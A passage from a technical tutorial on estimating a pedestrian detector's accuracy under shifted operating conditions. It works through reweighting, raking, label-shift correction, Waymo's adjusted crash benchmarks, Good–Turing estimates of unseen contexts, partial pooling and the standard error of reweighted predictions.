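| Day, rain | 0.20 | 30 | 0.20 |
| Night, clear | 0.30 | 20 | 0.20 |
| Night, rain | 0.20 | 15 | 0.10 |

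The last column is the product of the two before it, divided by the average of 30 pedestrians per hour. These shares give a predicted accuracy of 87.5%, five percentage points higher than the shares of hours give.

A context's share of driving time can differ just as much from its share of distance. *VLADriveBench* (2026), a benchmark for driving models that put their reasoning into words, checks ten times a second whether a vehicle's action matches its stated reasoning. Ten seconds at a red light produce 100 checks, while two seconds of cruising produce 20, so a plain average would mostly reflect the time spent stationary. The benchmark therefore averages the checks within each metre of road, then across metres.

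In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues cite an actuarial rule that exposure should be directly proportional to expected loss and practical to obtain and verify. These aims can conflict. The number of missed pedestrians is proportional to the number of pedestrians, but driving hours are easier to obtain. Developers can collect the hours and convert them to pedestrian counts, but this requires an estimate of pedestrians per hour in each context.

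Researchers must also count the same kind of event in both of the rates they compare. If human drivers cover 50 million miles and have 100 two-car collisions, their rate is 2 crashes per million miles, or 4 crashed vehicles per million miles. A taxi company that counts each of its own crashed vehicles should compare its rate with the second figure, but Scanlon and colleagues describe published comparisons that used the first.

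Researchers without mileage data sometimes substitute induced exposure, the number of crashes of a type that the technology shouldn't affect. One study of automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists used the number of times a car was hit from behind. According to Scanlon and colleagues, a larger analysis based on mileage later found that cars with automatic braking may be hit from behind slightly less often, which casts doubt on this substitute.

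### Joint frequencies and raking

Separate sources usually give the frequency of each feature on its own, known as a *margin*. The customer might know that half of the pedestrians appear at night and 40% in rain. Multiplying the margins gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for rainy nights, 0.30 for dry nights, 0.20 for rainy days and 0.30 for dry days. The prediction of 82.5% uses these figures, but multiplication is correct only if rain is equally common by day and by night.

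If rain falls mostly at night, the true probabilities might be 0.45 for clear days, 0.05 for daytime rain, 0.15 for clear nights and 0.35 for rainy nights. The margins are the same, but the predicted accuracy is

0.45 × 95% + 0.05 × 90% + 0.15 × 80% + 0.35 × 60% = 80.25%.

The error of 2.25 points arises because rain lowers the success rate by 5 points during the day and by 20 points at night. With the overall probabilities of rain and night held fixed, each extra 0.01 of probability on rainy nights lowers the overall success rate by (20 − 5) × 0.01 = 0.15 points. The true probability of a rainy night is 0.15 higher than the product of those two probabilities. If rain lowered the success rate by the same number of points day and night, the joint probabilities wouldn't matter.

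The margins alone allow any probability of rainy nights from 0 to 0.40, which puts the predicted accuracy between 85.5% and 79.5%. Narrowing this range requires information about how the features occur together.

*Raking*, also called iterative proportional fitting, takes this information from another table and adjusts it to match the known margins. For example, hourly records from a neighbouring town might show how rain and darkness coincide there, even though that town has less of both. The developers scale the night and day entries to match their known totals, then do the same for the rain and clear entries. The second step disturbs the totals from the first, so they repeat both steps until the table stops changing.

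| | Day, clear | Day, rain | Night, clear | Night, rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring town | 0.7000 | 0.1000 | 0.0500 | 0.1500 |
| After scaling night to 0.5 | 0.4375 | 0.0625 | 0.1250 | 0.3750 |
| After scaling rain to 0.4 | 0.4667 | 0.0571 | 0.1333 | 0.3429 |
| Final table | 0.4500 | 0.0500 | 0.1500 | 0.3500 |

The prediction is 80.7% after one round and 80.25% at the end. Raking scales rows and columns, which never changes the table's odds ratio, the product of the clear-day and rainy-night entries divided by the product of the other two. Raking recovers the exact true table here because the odds ratio is 21 in both the town and the customer's domain.

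For the same reason, raking can't recover an association that the starting table lacks. In the detector's test set, rain is equally common by day and by night, so the odds ratio is 1. Raking from that table gives the product of the margins and a prediction of 82.5%. Raking also can't fill a cell that starts at zero, since any multiple of zero is zero. If the starting table comes from a neighbouring town that never had snow at night, the final table will show no snow at night.

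### Mislabelled contexts

Using software to label contexts tends to pull the prediction back towards the test score. Suppose a program labels 80% of rainy cases as rainy, but also 10% of clear ones. Among night-time pedestrians in the customer's original mix, 60% are in clear weather and 40% in rain, so the true success rate is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 60% = 72%, compared with 75% for the 200 night photographs in the test set.

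The program labels 55 of those photographs as rainy, and the detector succeeded on 36 of them, or 65.5%. It succeeded on 114 of the other 145, or 78.6%. In operation, the program labels 38% of pedestrians as rainy, so the predicted accuracy is 0.38 × 65.5% + 0.62 × 78.6% = 73.6%. This prediction corrects less than half of the three-point difference.

This happens because the label "rainy" covers different mixtures of weather in testing and in operation. Clear-weather photographs make up 27% of those labelled "rainy" in testing, but only 16% in operation. Stability can therefore hold for the true contexts but fail for the labelled ones.

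The developers can fix this by having people label the 200 test photographs, which restores the success rates of 80% and 60%. They then correct the estimate of how often it rains in operation. The program's share of rainy labels, 0.38, equals 0.8 times the true share of rain plus 0.1 times the share of clear weather, so the true share of rain is (0.38 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.40. The predicted accuracy is then 72%. This correction assumes that the program mislabels each kind of weather at the same rate in operation as on the test photographs.

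### Estimating weights from slicing functions

Counting the cases in every context becomes impractical when there are many features. The MANDOLINE framework by Chen and colleagues instead estimates importance weights by fitting a formula to the outputs of yes-or-no slicing functions written by developers. The method requires labelled test cases and an unlabelled operating sample.

The developers first divide the test cases into two halves, one for learning the weights and the other for calculating the accuracy. They also state which pairs of functions are related. Let φ(g) be the list of a case's function values, together with the product of the values for each related pair. The weight of the case is proportional to exp(δ · φ(g)), where δ is a list of coefficients. The method chooses the δ that maximises

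mean of δ · φ(g) over the operating sample − log [mean of exp(δ · φ(g)) over the test cases].

At the maximum, the weighted test cases have the same average as the operating sample for every entry in φ. This is what raking does when it starts from the test set. If the developers write one function for night and one for rain but don't mark them as related, the method matches only the two margins and predicts 82.5%, even though rain falls mostly at night in the operating sample. If they mark the pair as related, the weights become 0.75, 0.25, 1 and 7, and the prediction is 80.25%. The model allows each function at most one such link.

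To allow for noisy functions, developers supply two *correction matrices* for each function, one per domain. Each two-by-two matrix contains the probability of each true value given the function's output. For the rain-labelling program, 73% of the night-time cases labelled rainy are truly rainy in testing, and 84% are in operation. Chen and colleagues suggest filling in the matrices from earlier evaluations of the functions or from the developers' confidence in them.

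In simulations with noisy functions, Chen and colleagues found that the correction improved the estimates. In the night-time example, however, the prediction stays at 73.6% even with the correct matrices. The method recovers the true share of rain, but then gives all cases with the same label the same average weight. These weights are 1.38 for "rainy" and 0.86 for "clear", the same as without the correction. The correction can help when the program makes different mistakes in the two domains.

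Chen and colleagues also derived a limit on the error that holds with a chosen probability, 1 − ε. It is the sum of three parts:

- The part for hidden variables measures how much their frequencies differ between the domains within each context.
- The part for wrong correction matrices grows with the errors in the matrices and with the largest importance weight.
- The sampling part is proportional to the largest estimated weight and to √(log(4/ε) / n), where n is the number of labelled test cases. Four times as many cases halve it if the weights stay the same.

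When the functions are noiseless and capture the whole shift, the first two parts are zero and the estimate converges to the true accuracy.

The limit can be far above the actual error. On clear nights, unlit roads account for 20% of the test cases and 36% of the customer's cases. The shares of lit and unlit roads therefore each differ by 0.16, for a total of 0.32. Clear nights have probability 0.30, so the part of the limit that covers hidden variables is 0.30 × 0.32, or 9.6 points. The actual error from ignoring street lighting is 1.2 points. The limit is large because it allows for a detector that always succeeds under street lamps and always fails without them.

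### When the contexts are the true classes

Sometimes the context is the correct answer itself. Suppose the customer's vehicles also have a classifier that sorts road users into pedestrians and cyclists. It labels 95% of pedestrians and 70% of cyclists correctly. Cyclists made up 20% of its test set, so its test score was 90%. To predict its accuracy elsewhere, the developers need the share of cyclists there, but with an unlabelled sample they have only the classifier's guesses.

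Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, showed how to work back from the guesses. They assume *label shift*, which means that the frequencies of the classes change but the appearance of each class doesn't. The classifier then confuses the classes at the same rates as in testing. If it labels 31% of the customer's road users as cyclists, the true shares satisfy

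0.95 · P(pedestrian) + 0.30 · P(cyclist) = 0.69

0.05 · P(pedestrian) + 0.70 · P(cyclist) = 0.31.

The coefficients form the classifier's *confusion matrix*, and inverting it gives 60% pedestrians and 40% cyclists. The predicted accuracy is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% = 85%. Using the classifier's guesses without this correction would give 87.25%. Lipton and colleagues solve an equivalent set of equations for the importance weights, which are 0.75 for pedestrians and 2 for cyclists. After submitting their paper, they learned that epidemiologists had used this kind of estimator in 1966. They also name Saerens and colleagues (2002) as a forerunner.

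The method requires coverage of the classes and an invertible confusion matrix. A classifier that barely distinguishes the classes can still have an invertible matrix, but it magnifies small errors. In the example, an error of one percentage point in the share labelled as cyclists changes the estimated share of cyclists by 1 / (0.70 − 0.05) ≈ 1.5 points. If the classifier labelled 50% of cyclists and 45% of pedestrians as cyclists, the same error would change the estimate by 20 points.

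Label shift is plausible when the class causes the appearance, as a disease causes symptoms. Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia predictor that relies on coughs. During an epidemic, a cough is more likely to mean pneumonia, so the covariate-shift assumption fails. Pneumonia still causes the same symptoms, so the label-shift assumption holds. With road users, the label-shift assumption would fail if the customer's cyclists rode cargo bikes that the test set lacked.

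Inversion can also produce impossible values. If the classifier labelled only 3% of road users as cyclists, the estimated share would be −3%. Daba, McIntosh and Mahalanobis (2023), in *Adapting Classifiers To Changing Class Priors During Deployment*, avoid this by requiring the shares to lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and finding those that best fit the observed labels. They used the estimated shares to adjust a classifier's decisions in 12 simulated settings. For one network on a set of images in 100 classes, the constrained fit gave the best or joint best accuracy of three estimates in eight settings. Its advantage over plain inversion with negative values set to zero was mostly under one percentage point.

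### Waymo's adjustment of human crash rates

Waymo uses the reweighting formula to compare its driverless taxis with human drivers. People crash more often in busy areas and late at night, and the taxis spend more time in those conditions than most drivers do, so a plain average of human crash rates is a poor comparison. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024), written entirely by Waymo employees, calculates how often human drivers would crash if they drove where Waymo's taxis drive.

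They divided three counties into map cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and calculated the human crash rate in each. The crashes came from police reports for 2022, and the mileage from federal traffic counts multiplied by road length. The adjusted benchmark is

Σ m_W(s) · λ_H(s) / Σ m_W(s), summed over all cells s

where m_W(s) is Waymo's mileage in cell s and λ_H(s) is the number of human-driven vehicles that crash there per mile. The cells are the contexts, and the crash rate replaces the success rate. Waymo's mileage came from the vehicles' own records of 21.9 million driverless miles up to June 2024. About 0.01% of it fell in cells without human mileage data, which the researchers excluded.

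In San Francisco, the adjustment raised the human benchmark from 5.86 to 8.08 police-reported crashes per million miles, a factor of 1.38. The factor was 1.21 for Los Angeles and 1.14 for Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix. The effect depended on crash severity. For crashes with serious or fatal injuries, the factor was 1.47 in San Francisco but 0.99 in Los Angeles.

The researchers adjusted for time of day only in San Francisco, the one place where they had hourly figures for miles driven by humans. Those figures were from 2016.

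| Time | Waymo's miles | Human miles | Crash rate relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6 am | 5.6% | 2.8% | 1.31 |
| 6–9 am | 9.0% | 14.9% | 0.66 |
| 9 am–3:30 pm | 15.7% | 37.9% | 0.96 |
| 3:30–6:30 pm | 29.2% | 20.4% | 0.99 |
| 6:30 pm–3 am | 40.5% | 24.1% | 1.25 |

Weighting the last column by Waymo's miles gives about 1.08, and the researchers report 1.07. They could not combine this time-of-day factor with the location factor because they had no table of human mileage by both place and time. Multiplying 1.38 by 1.07 would repeat the independence error if, for example, Waymo's night-time trips were concentrated in the most dangerous areas. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues also warn that coarse cells bring the adjusted benchmark closer to the unadjusted one, and that other risk factors may differ within a cell.

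Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues later obtained hourly traffic volumes from Inrix, a traffic-data company, for *Do time of day and day of week matter*. Combining location with time and day for 127 million driverless miles in four counties raised the benchmark by a factor of 1.41 to 1.71. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), only 1.5% of human mileage falls between midnight and 4 am, when crash rates are two to six times the average. Waymo's share of mileage overnight is four times as large.

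Scanlon and colleagues found that Waymo's taxis were involved in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than the adjusted benchmark. Without the adjustment, the reduction would still be roughly 69 to 75%. Teoh and colleagues, who work outside Waymo, matched the areas, years and road types but not the hours, and found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would report to the police. If Waymo's taxis do drive more at dangerous times, leaving out the hours made the human drivers look safer relative to Waymo's taxis.

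### Changing frequencies and ranges of mixes

The mix of contexts can change after developers estimate it. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a neighbourhood with a low crash rate, and the location factor was below 1. The factor rose above 1 as the service expanded into the northeast of the city, then levelled off. A year later, an adjustment based on the first months would have moved the benchmark in the wrong direction.

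Accuracy can vary by season even if the prediction for the whole year is right. Suppose clear days have a probability of 0.60 in the summer half of the year and 0.30 in the winter half, while rainy nights have a probability of 0.20 in summer and 0.50 in winter. The other two contexts stay at 0.05 and 0.15 all year. If both halves have the same number of pedestrians, the predicted accuracy is 80.25% for the year, 85.5% for the summer and 75.0% for the winter. A customer who starts in October should use the winter figure.

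Developers can recalculate the context shares from logs every month without labelling any outcomes. For classifiers, Lipton and colleagues suggest testing whether the distribution of predicted classes has changed. Under label shift, this distribution changes only if the true class frequencies do. But the test can't distinguish a change in class frequencies from a change in how a class looks.

When the future mix is uncertain, the developers can calculate predictions for a range of plausible mixes. Suppose they expect between 40% and 60% of pedestrians to appear at night and between 30% and 50% in rain, and know nothing about how the two coincide. With n for the probability of night, r for rain and x for both together, the first detector's predicted accuracy in percent is

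95 − 15n − 5r − 15x.

The lowest value is 76.0%, when n is 0.6, r is 0.5 and all the rain falls at night. The highest is 87.5%, when n is 0.4, r is 0.3 and all the rain falls by day. If the developers also know that rain is at least as common at night as by day, the highest value drops to 85.7%. This range covers the values that the assumed limits allow and, unlike a confidence interval, has no probability attached to it.

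A customer can still choose between detectors when the range of predicted accuracy is wide. Under the same limits, the second detector's predicted accuracy is between 84.5% and 88.0%, which overlaps with the first detector's range. But both detectors would face the same mix of contexts, so the customer should compare them on each possible mix. The second detector's predicted accuracy is higher for every mix within these limits, by 0.5 to 8.5 points.

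## Contexts with few or no tests

Suppose 5% of the customer's pedestrians appear in snow, but none of the 1,000 test photographs shows snow. The other four contexts keep their relative proportions, so their probabilities fall to 0.285, 0.19, 0.285 and 0.19.

The formula gives no value for snow, because the measured success rate would be zero successes divided by zero tests. The four tested contexts contribute 0.95 × 82.5% = 78.4% to the overall accuracy. Snow adds between 0 and 5 points, depending on what share of pedestrians the detector finds in snow. If everything else in the prediction is right, the true accuracy lies between 78.4% and 83.4%.

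Software can easily hide this range. If a program joins the table of success rates to the table of context probabilities and keeps only the rows that appear in both, it drops snow. If it then divides by the remaining probability of 0.95 so that the weights add up to 1, it prints 82.5%, the same prediction as before snow was included. This renormalisation amounts to assuming that the detector finds 82.5% of pedestrians in snow. A program that skips the division prints 78.4%, which amounts to assuming that the detector finds none in snow. Readers can't tell from either number that 5% of the operating domain is untested, so the program should print the untested probability next to every prediction.

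### Four ways to handle an untested context

The best remedy is to test the detector in snow, and fifty photographs would remove most of the uncertainty. If the detector found half of the pedestrians in them, its success rate in snow would have a standard error of about 7 points. Snow is only a twentieth of operation, so this would add an error of about 0.35 points to the overall prediction, compared with a range 5 points wide without any snow tests.

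If nobody can collect snow photographs in time, the customer can keep the vehicles off the road when it snows. The operating domain then consists of only the four tested contexts, so renormalising is correct and gives a prediction of 82.5%. But the restriction has to work in practice. If it removes only four fifths of the pedestrians in snow, about 1% of the remaining pedestrians still appear in snow, and the prediction becomes a range of 81.6% to 82.7%.

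If the vehicles must drive in snow untested, the developers can report the range itself. With sums over the tested contexts only, and u for the untested probability,

Σ p_O(c) · g(c) ≤ accuracy ≤ Σ p_O(c) · g(c) + u.

Further assumptions can narrow the range. For example, the developers may be confident that snow is no easier than rain at the same time of day. If snow also occurs by day and by night in the same proportions as rain, the detector finds at most 75% of pedestrians in snow, and the upper limit falls to 82.1%. The renormalised prediction of 82.5% is then above the range.

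The second detector's range, 82.2% to 87.2%, overlaps with the first detector's. But the second detector leads by 3.8 points over the tested contexts, so the first could catch up only if its success rate in snow were at least 76 points higher than the second's.

The last option is to assume failure in every untested context, as O'Brien and colleagues did in 2021. The customer gets a single number, 78.4%, which already assumes failure in snow, so poor performance there cannot make it an overestimate. However, this number doesn't distinguish poor performance from missing evidence. A detector that fails often in well-tested contexts could have the same predicted accuracy as a better one with large gaps in its tests.

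Assuming that the detector fails in untested contexts is conservative only about those contexts, and the other three terms of the error can still make the prediction too high. Suppose the detector finds half of the pedestrians in snow but only 60% on the customer's clear nights, instead of 80%, because most of the streets are unlit. The true accuracy is then 75.2%, 3.2 points below the prediction that assumed failure in snow. O'Brien and colleagues applied their rule to Cityscapes, a set of street images from German cities, and still predicted a higher detection rate than they observed.

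### Contexts that nobody listed

The developers at least know how common snow is. Other situations may be missing from their list, such as pedestrians in smoke or in a carnival parade. They cannot look up the frequency of a context they have not thought of, but a log of operation contains evidence about the total probability of such contexts.

Suppose people describe the situation in each of 2,000 logged encounters with pedestrians, then sort the descriptions into types, and 30 types occur exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the probability that the next encounter belongs to a type not yet in the log:

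types seen once / number of observations = 30 / 2,000 = 1.5%.

This is because 30 of the 2,000 encounters in the log are each the only one of their type, so each would have been new to a log of the other 1,999.

The algebra is short. If type y has probability p_y, the probability that n independent encounters all miss it is (1 − p_y)^n. The expected total probability of the missing types is therefore

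Σ p_y · (1 − p_y)^n, summed over all types y.

The probability that type y occurs exactly once in n + 1 encounters is (n + 1) · p_y · (1 − p_y)^n. Summing over all types gives the expected number of types seen once, and dividing by n + 1 gives the same sum as above. *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting, notes that dividing the number of types seen once in n observations by n therefore estimates the missing probability after n − 1 observations. As an estimate of the missing probability after n observations, it is slightly too high on average, and after a single observation it is always 100%. With 2,000 observations, the difference is negligible.

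The log must come from the operating domain, because types that occur once in the test set only help estimate what is missing from the test domain. The encounters must also be independent. If the log contains ten consecutive frames of the same parade, the parade counts as seen ten times instead of once, and the estimate is too low.

The estimate also depends on how finely people sort the encounters. It would be zero if the four original contexts were the only types, because none would occur just once, and 100% if the descriptions were so detailed that no two encounters matched. Two encounters should count as different types roughly when they differ in ways that might affect detection.

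Some types, such as snow, appear in the log but not in the test set. The developers can count these directly, without a Good–Turing estimate. If snow makes up 5% of operation and unlisted contexts another 1.5%, the untested probability is 6.5% and the range widens to 77.1–83.6%.

### Estimating unknown scenarios in automated driving

ISO 21448 is a safety standard for hazards that can arise even when no component has failed. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), the standard requires developers to evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and to show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown scenarios is low enough.

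Counting scenario types isn't enough for this. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) lists the classes a classification scheme allows, identifies those missing from recorded drives, and calculates the share observed. By this measure, the pedestrian photographs cover four of five contexts, or 80%, although these four make up 95% of operation. Such a list also omits any class the scheme's designers didn't think of. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, add that even 100% coverage leaves the remaining risk unknown, because coverage criteria don't translate into a probability of failure.

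A different calculation gives an upper limit on how common any one missing type is likely to be. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) calculates how many scenarios must be recorded for a dataset to include, with a chosen confidence, every category above a given probability. A type with a probability of 0.15% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 2,000 independent encounters, so any particular missing type is probably rarer than that. But 30 missing types with a probability of 0.05% each would add up to 1.5%. Predicting deployed accuracy requires this total, which the Good–Turing estimate provides.

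The patent *Method for Estimating Coverage of the Area of Traffic Scenarios* uses the Good–Toulmin and Efron–Thisted estimators, which are related to Good–Turing, to predict how many new types further recording would reveal. Developers can use this prediction to help decide whether to keep recording. If the log grew to 4,000 encounters and contained 56 types seen once, the estimated missing probability would fall only from 1.5% to 1.4%. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if rare failure triggers are this numerous, finding enough of the unknown hazards may be too expensive.

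If the developers fixed their list of contexts before recording the log, an easier method is to count the share of encounters that fit no context on the list. If all 2,000 encounters fit, the developers can be 95% confident that unlisted contexts have a total probability below 0.15%. *Scenario-Representativeness Checking*, a guide from the Austrian Institute of Technology, describes the complementary measure, the probability that a random real-world case fits one of the listed scenarios, together with a level of confidence.

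Good–Turing counts a type as seen after one occurrence, which is too few to measure a success rate. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) therefore defines the blind-spot mass as the total operating probability of states with fewer than a chosen number of cases. If the pedestrian detector's developers require 100 tests per context, rainy nights have too few, with only 50, and the blind-spot mass is 19% + 5% = 24%. Overall accuracy is then 0.76 times the accuracy in well-tested contexts plus 0.24 times the accuracy in the others.

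Pal and colleagues report a blind-spot mass of about 95% for both wrist-sensor motion data and 275 hospital admissions, using a minimum of five cases. These figures mostly reflect how finely they divided the data. They sorted the admissions by diagnosis code, which left few groups with at least five patients. They also used observed frequencies instead of the Good–Turing estimate, so they assigned zero probability to every state absent from the data.

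### Pooling thinly tested contexts

The assume-failure rule stops applying to a context once that context has one test. If the detector finds the pedestrian in a single snow photograph, its success rate in snow changes from an assumed 0% to a measured 100%, and the predicted accuracy rises from 78.4% to 83.4%.

*Partial pooling* avoids such jumps by combining a context's own results with those of other contexts. The fewer tests a context has, the closer its estimate is to the average of the others. In the beta-binomial model, a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), describes what the developers expect of a success rate before testing. Its mean is a / (a + b). After k successes in n tests, the estimated success rate is

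(a + k) / (a + b + n).

For example, a Beta(8, 2) prior has a mean of 80% and carries as much weight as ten earlier tests with eight successes. If the detector then finds all four pedestrians in four snow photographs, its estimated success rate in snow is (8 + 4) / (10 + 4) = 86%, not 100%. This lowers the prediction for the customer from 83.4% to 82.7%. The 95% interval for the success rate in snow is still wide after only four tests, from 64% to 98%. With 40 successes in 40 tests, the estimate would be 96%.

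Developers can base the beta distribution on the contexts they have tested thoroughly. The detector's four measured rates average 81%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Beta(8, 2) has a standard deviation of 12 points, so a developer who uses it assumes that rates vary slightly less across contexts than these four do.

*Multilevel regression with poststratification* extends partial pooling to contexts defined by several features. The regression estimates an effect for each time of day and each type of weather, and can add one for each combination. It pulls effects estimated from few cases towards zero. Survey statisticians call the reweighting step that follows "poststratification". Andrew Gelman and Thomas Little developed the method for surveys in 1997. Researchers later used it to forecast the 2012 US presidential election from a survey of Xbox users, 93% of whom were male, compared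 with 47% of the electorate. The adjusted estimates agreed with those from large representative polls.

Regression can also estimate accuracy in a context with no tests from results in related contexts. Suppose the developers had no tests on rainy nights. The detector's odds of success are 19 to 1 on clear days, 9 to 1 on rainy days and 4 to 1 on clear nights. If rain lowers the odds by the same factor at night as by day, the odds on rainy nights are 4 × 9/19 ≈ 1.9 to 1, a success rate of 65%. The actual tests gave 60%. Rainy nights make up 20% of cases in the customer's original mix, so using the estimate instead of the test result changes the predicted overall accuracy by 1.1 points. Without any assumption about rainy nights, the possible range for overall accuracy would be 20 points wide.

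Pooling assumes that the developers had no reason, before seeing the results, to expect the thinly tested context to be easier or harder than the others, apart from differences included in the regression. Snow probably violates this assumption. Contexts with few tests are often also rare in the training data, so the detector may perform worse in them than the average of the common contexts suggests. If so, pooling makes the prediction too high. Developers can lower the expected success rate for such contexts or add a regression variable such as the number of training images from each context.

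Evaluators should mark which success rates come from tests in the context itself. A multilevel regression can produce a success rate for snow even when the test set has no photographs of snow, and that rate looks like any other in the output. Where failing to detect a pedestrian could be fatal, evaluators shouldn't replace the lower bound on the success rate with an estimate pooled across contexts.

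### Combining small cells of the input space

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, apply the reweighting formula to very small cells of a classifier's input space instead of named contexts. They estimate the probability that the classifier mislabels a random input in operation:

1. Find the smallest distance between two data points with different true labels. Make the cells smaller than this, so that each cell should have only one true label.
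2. Fit a smooth probability density to a sample of operating data, which needs no labels, and use it to estimate the probability of each cell.
3. Draw random inputs from each cell and count how often the classifier's label differs from the true one.
4. Multiply each cell's failure rate by its probability and add up the products. Combine the variances of the estimates to obtain an upper bound.

When a cell contains labelled data, the researchers take its true label from that data. If the labels disagree, they assume the cell has a failure rate of 100%. When a cell has no labelled data, they treat the label the classifier gives most often there as the true one.

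This vote makes the method unreliable for untested contexts. If a classifier with two possible labels mislabels 90% of the inputs in an empty cell, the vote picks the wrong label, and the estimated failure rate is 10%. A detector that consistently missed pedestrians in snow would appear to work well there. Zhao and colleagues assume that the classifier beats random guessing in every cell, and concede that this is a strong assumption if the classifier performs very badly in some regions.

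The experiments tested the method on three sets of points in a square and two sets of images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes).

| Data | Cells evaluated | Test error | Estimated probability of misclassification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, main example | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Points, sparse | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Points, dense | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.52% |
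| MNIST | 170,000 | 2.35% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 23,000 | 8.53% | 23.4% |

Zhao and colleagues assume that their data represent operation. If so, the test error and the estimate measure the same probability, yet for the sparse points the estimate is only about a tenth of the test error. They attribute the low estimates for the point datasets to the models' robustness, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change the label. The vote in empty cells may be another reason, since it can count consistent errors as successes.

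Their upper bound for the main example, 0.490%, also looks too low. Their formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, which gives about 0.9% with their listed variance of 0.000004.

Images have too many pixels for a complete grid of cells. The researchers therefore used a neural network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, divided this smaller space into cells, and evaluated only the most probable ones. They suggest continuing until the evaluated cells cover, for example, 99% of the operating probability, and then assuming failure in the rest, which adds at most one percentage point to the estimated failure rate. At 6.74 seconds per cell, evaluating the 23,000 cells for CIFAR-10 takes about 43 hours of computing.

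*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extends the method by evaluating a random sample of small neighbourhoods instead of the most probable cells. It weights each neighbourhood's failure rate by its operating probability and divides by the total weight. Because it samples only around images already collected, regions without images are left out of the estimate, and the division hides the gap just as it did for snow. Dong and colleagues expect most empty cells to stay empty, because few tiny cells correspond to physically possible images. This is a good reason to ignore random pixel noise, but not snow, which is physically possible.

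### Marking untested regions with a decision tree

O'Brien, Bukowski and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping DNN Embedding Manifolds for Network Generalization Prediction*, leave the outcome in untested regions open. They divide the network's *embedding space*, which consists of the numbers that its second-to-last layer produces for each image. The networks they tested produce 1,664 or 4,096 such numbers. The algorithm requires labelled test images and an unlabelled sample from the operating domain:

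1. Fit a decision tree that predicts the outcome of each test image from its embedding. The outcomes are correct detections, correct rejections, misses and false alarms. The tree asks at most ten questions about any image, each comparing one number with a threshold, and every final branch, or leaf, serves as a context.
2. In each leaf, record the smallest and largest test value of every number that the tree used to reach it. These limits form a box around the tested region.
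3. Run the operating images through the network and the tree. If an image falls outside the box of its leaf in any of these numbers, assign it to an extra leaf labelled "unknown".
4. Multiply each leaf's outcome rates by the share of operating images inside its box, and add up the products. Report the unknown share separately.

Counting the unknown images first as correct and then as failures gives the same kind of range as the bounds for snow. The observed failure rate fell within this range in nearly all of the experiments. Developers need images from the operating domain, but they don't need to name contexts or estimate their frequencies from weather records.

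The boxes can fail to flag unfamiliar images. Each box limits at most ten of the thousands of numbers, so an image can differ greatly in the rest and still count as tested. A box may also contain large gaps between the test images, and one unusual test image can stretch it. Suppose a sample of 1,000 operating images includes 50 with snow, and only 35 images, all with snow, fall outside the boxes. The method would report 3.5% of operation as unknown and give the other 15 snow images the success rates of the leaves they landed in. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a box may not always be appropriate, and suggest measuring the distance to the nearest test images instead.

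## Calculating the prediction and its uncertainty

The prediction of 82.5% comes from 1,000 photographs, and another 1,000 taken in the same way would have given a slightly different number. Reweighting makes this sampling error larger, because it gives the most weight to the contexts with the fewest tests.

### The standard error of a reweighted prediction

A single test in context c has variance g(c) · [1 − g(c)], since it either succeeds or fails. Averaging n(c) independent tests divides this by n(c), and multiplying the average by p_O(c) multiplies its variance by p_O(c)². The contexts have separate test cases, so their variances add up:

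variance of the prediction = Σ p_O(c)² · g(c) · [1 − g(c)] / n(c), summed over all contexts c

The standard error is the square root of this sum. The true success rates are unknown, so the developers enter the measured ones.

| Context | p_O(c) | g(c) | Tests n(c) | Variance (squared points) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, clear | 0.30 | 95% | 600 | 0.07 | 2% |
| Day, rain | 0.20 | 90% | 200 | 0.18 | 6% |
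| Night, clear | 0.30 | 80% | 150 | 0.96 | 31% |
| Night, rain | 0.20 | 60% | 50 | 1.92 | 61% |
| All | 1.00 | 82.5% | 1,000 | 3.13 | 100% |

The prediction's standard error is √3.13 = 1.77 points, compared with 0.95 points for the raw test score of 90%. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the prediction, from 79.0% to 86.0%. It accounts only for sampling error in the success rates, so it would be just as narrow if a hidden variable had made the prediction badly wrong.

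Rainy nights account for 61% of the variance but only 5% of the photographs. One more success on a rainy night would raise the prediction by 0.20 / 50 = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points, compared with 0.05 percentage points for one more success on a clear day.

### Effective sample size and clipped weights

The effective sample size summarises this loss of precision using only the importance weights w_i:

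effective sample size = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i², summed over all test cases i

The detector's weights of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 sum to 1,000 over all the photographs, and their squares sum to 1,750. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000² / 1,750 = 571. The rainy-night photographs contribute 800 of the 1,750 in the sum of squares. According to *Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference* (2026), the ratio of effective to actual sample size approaches a fixed value as the sample grows, so adding photographs in the same proportions would leave the ratio at 57%.

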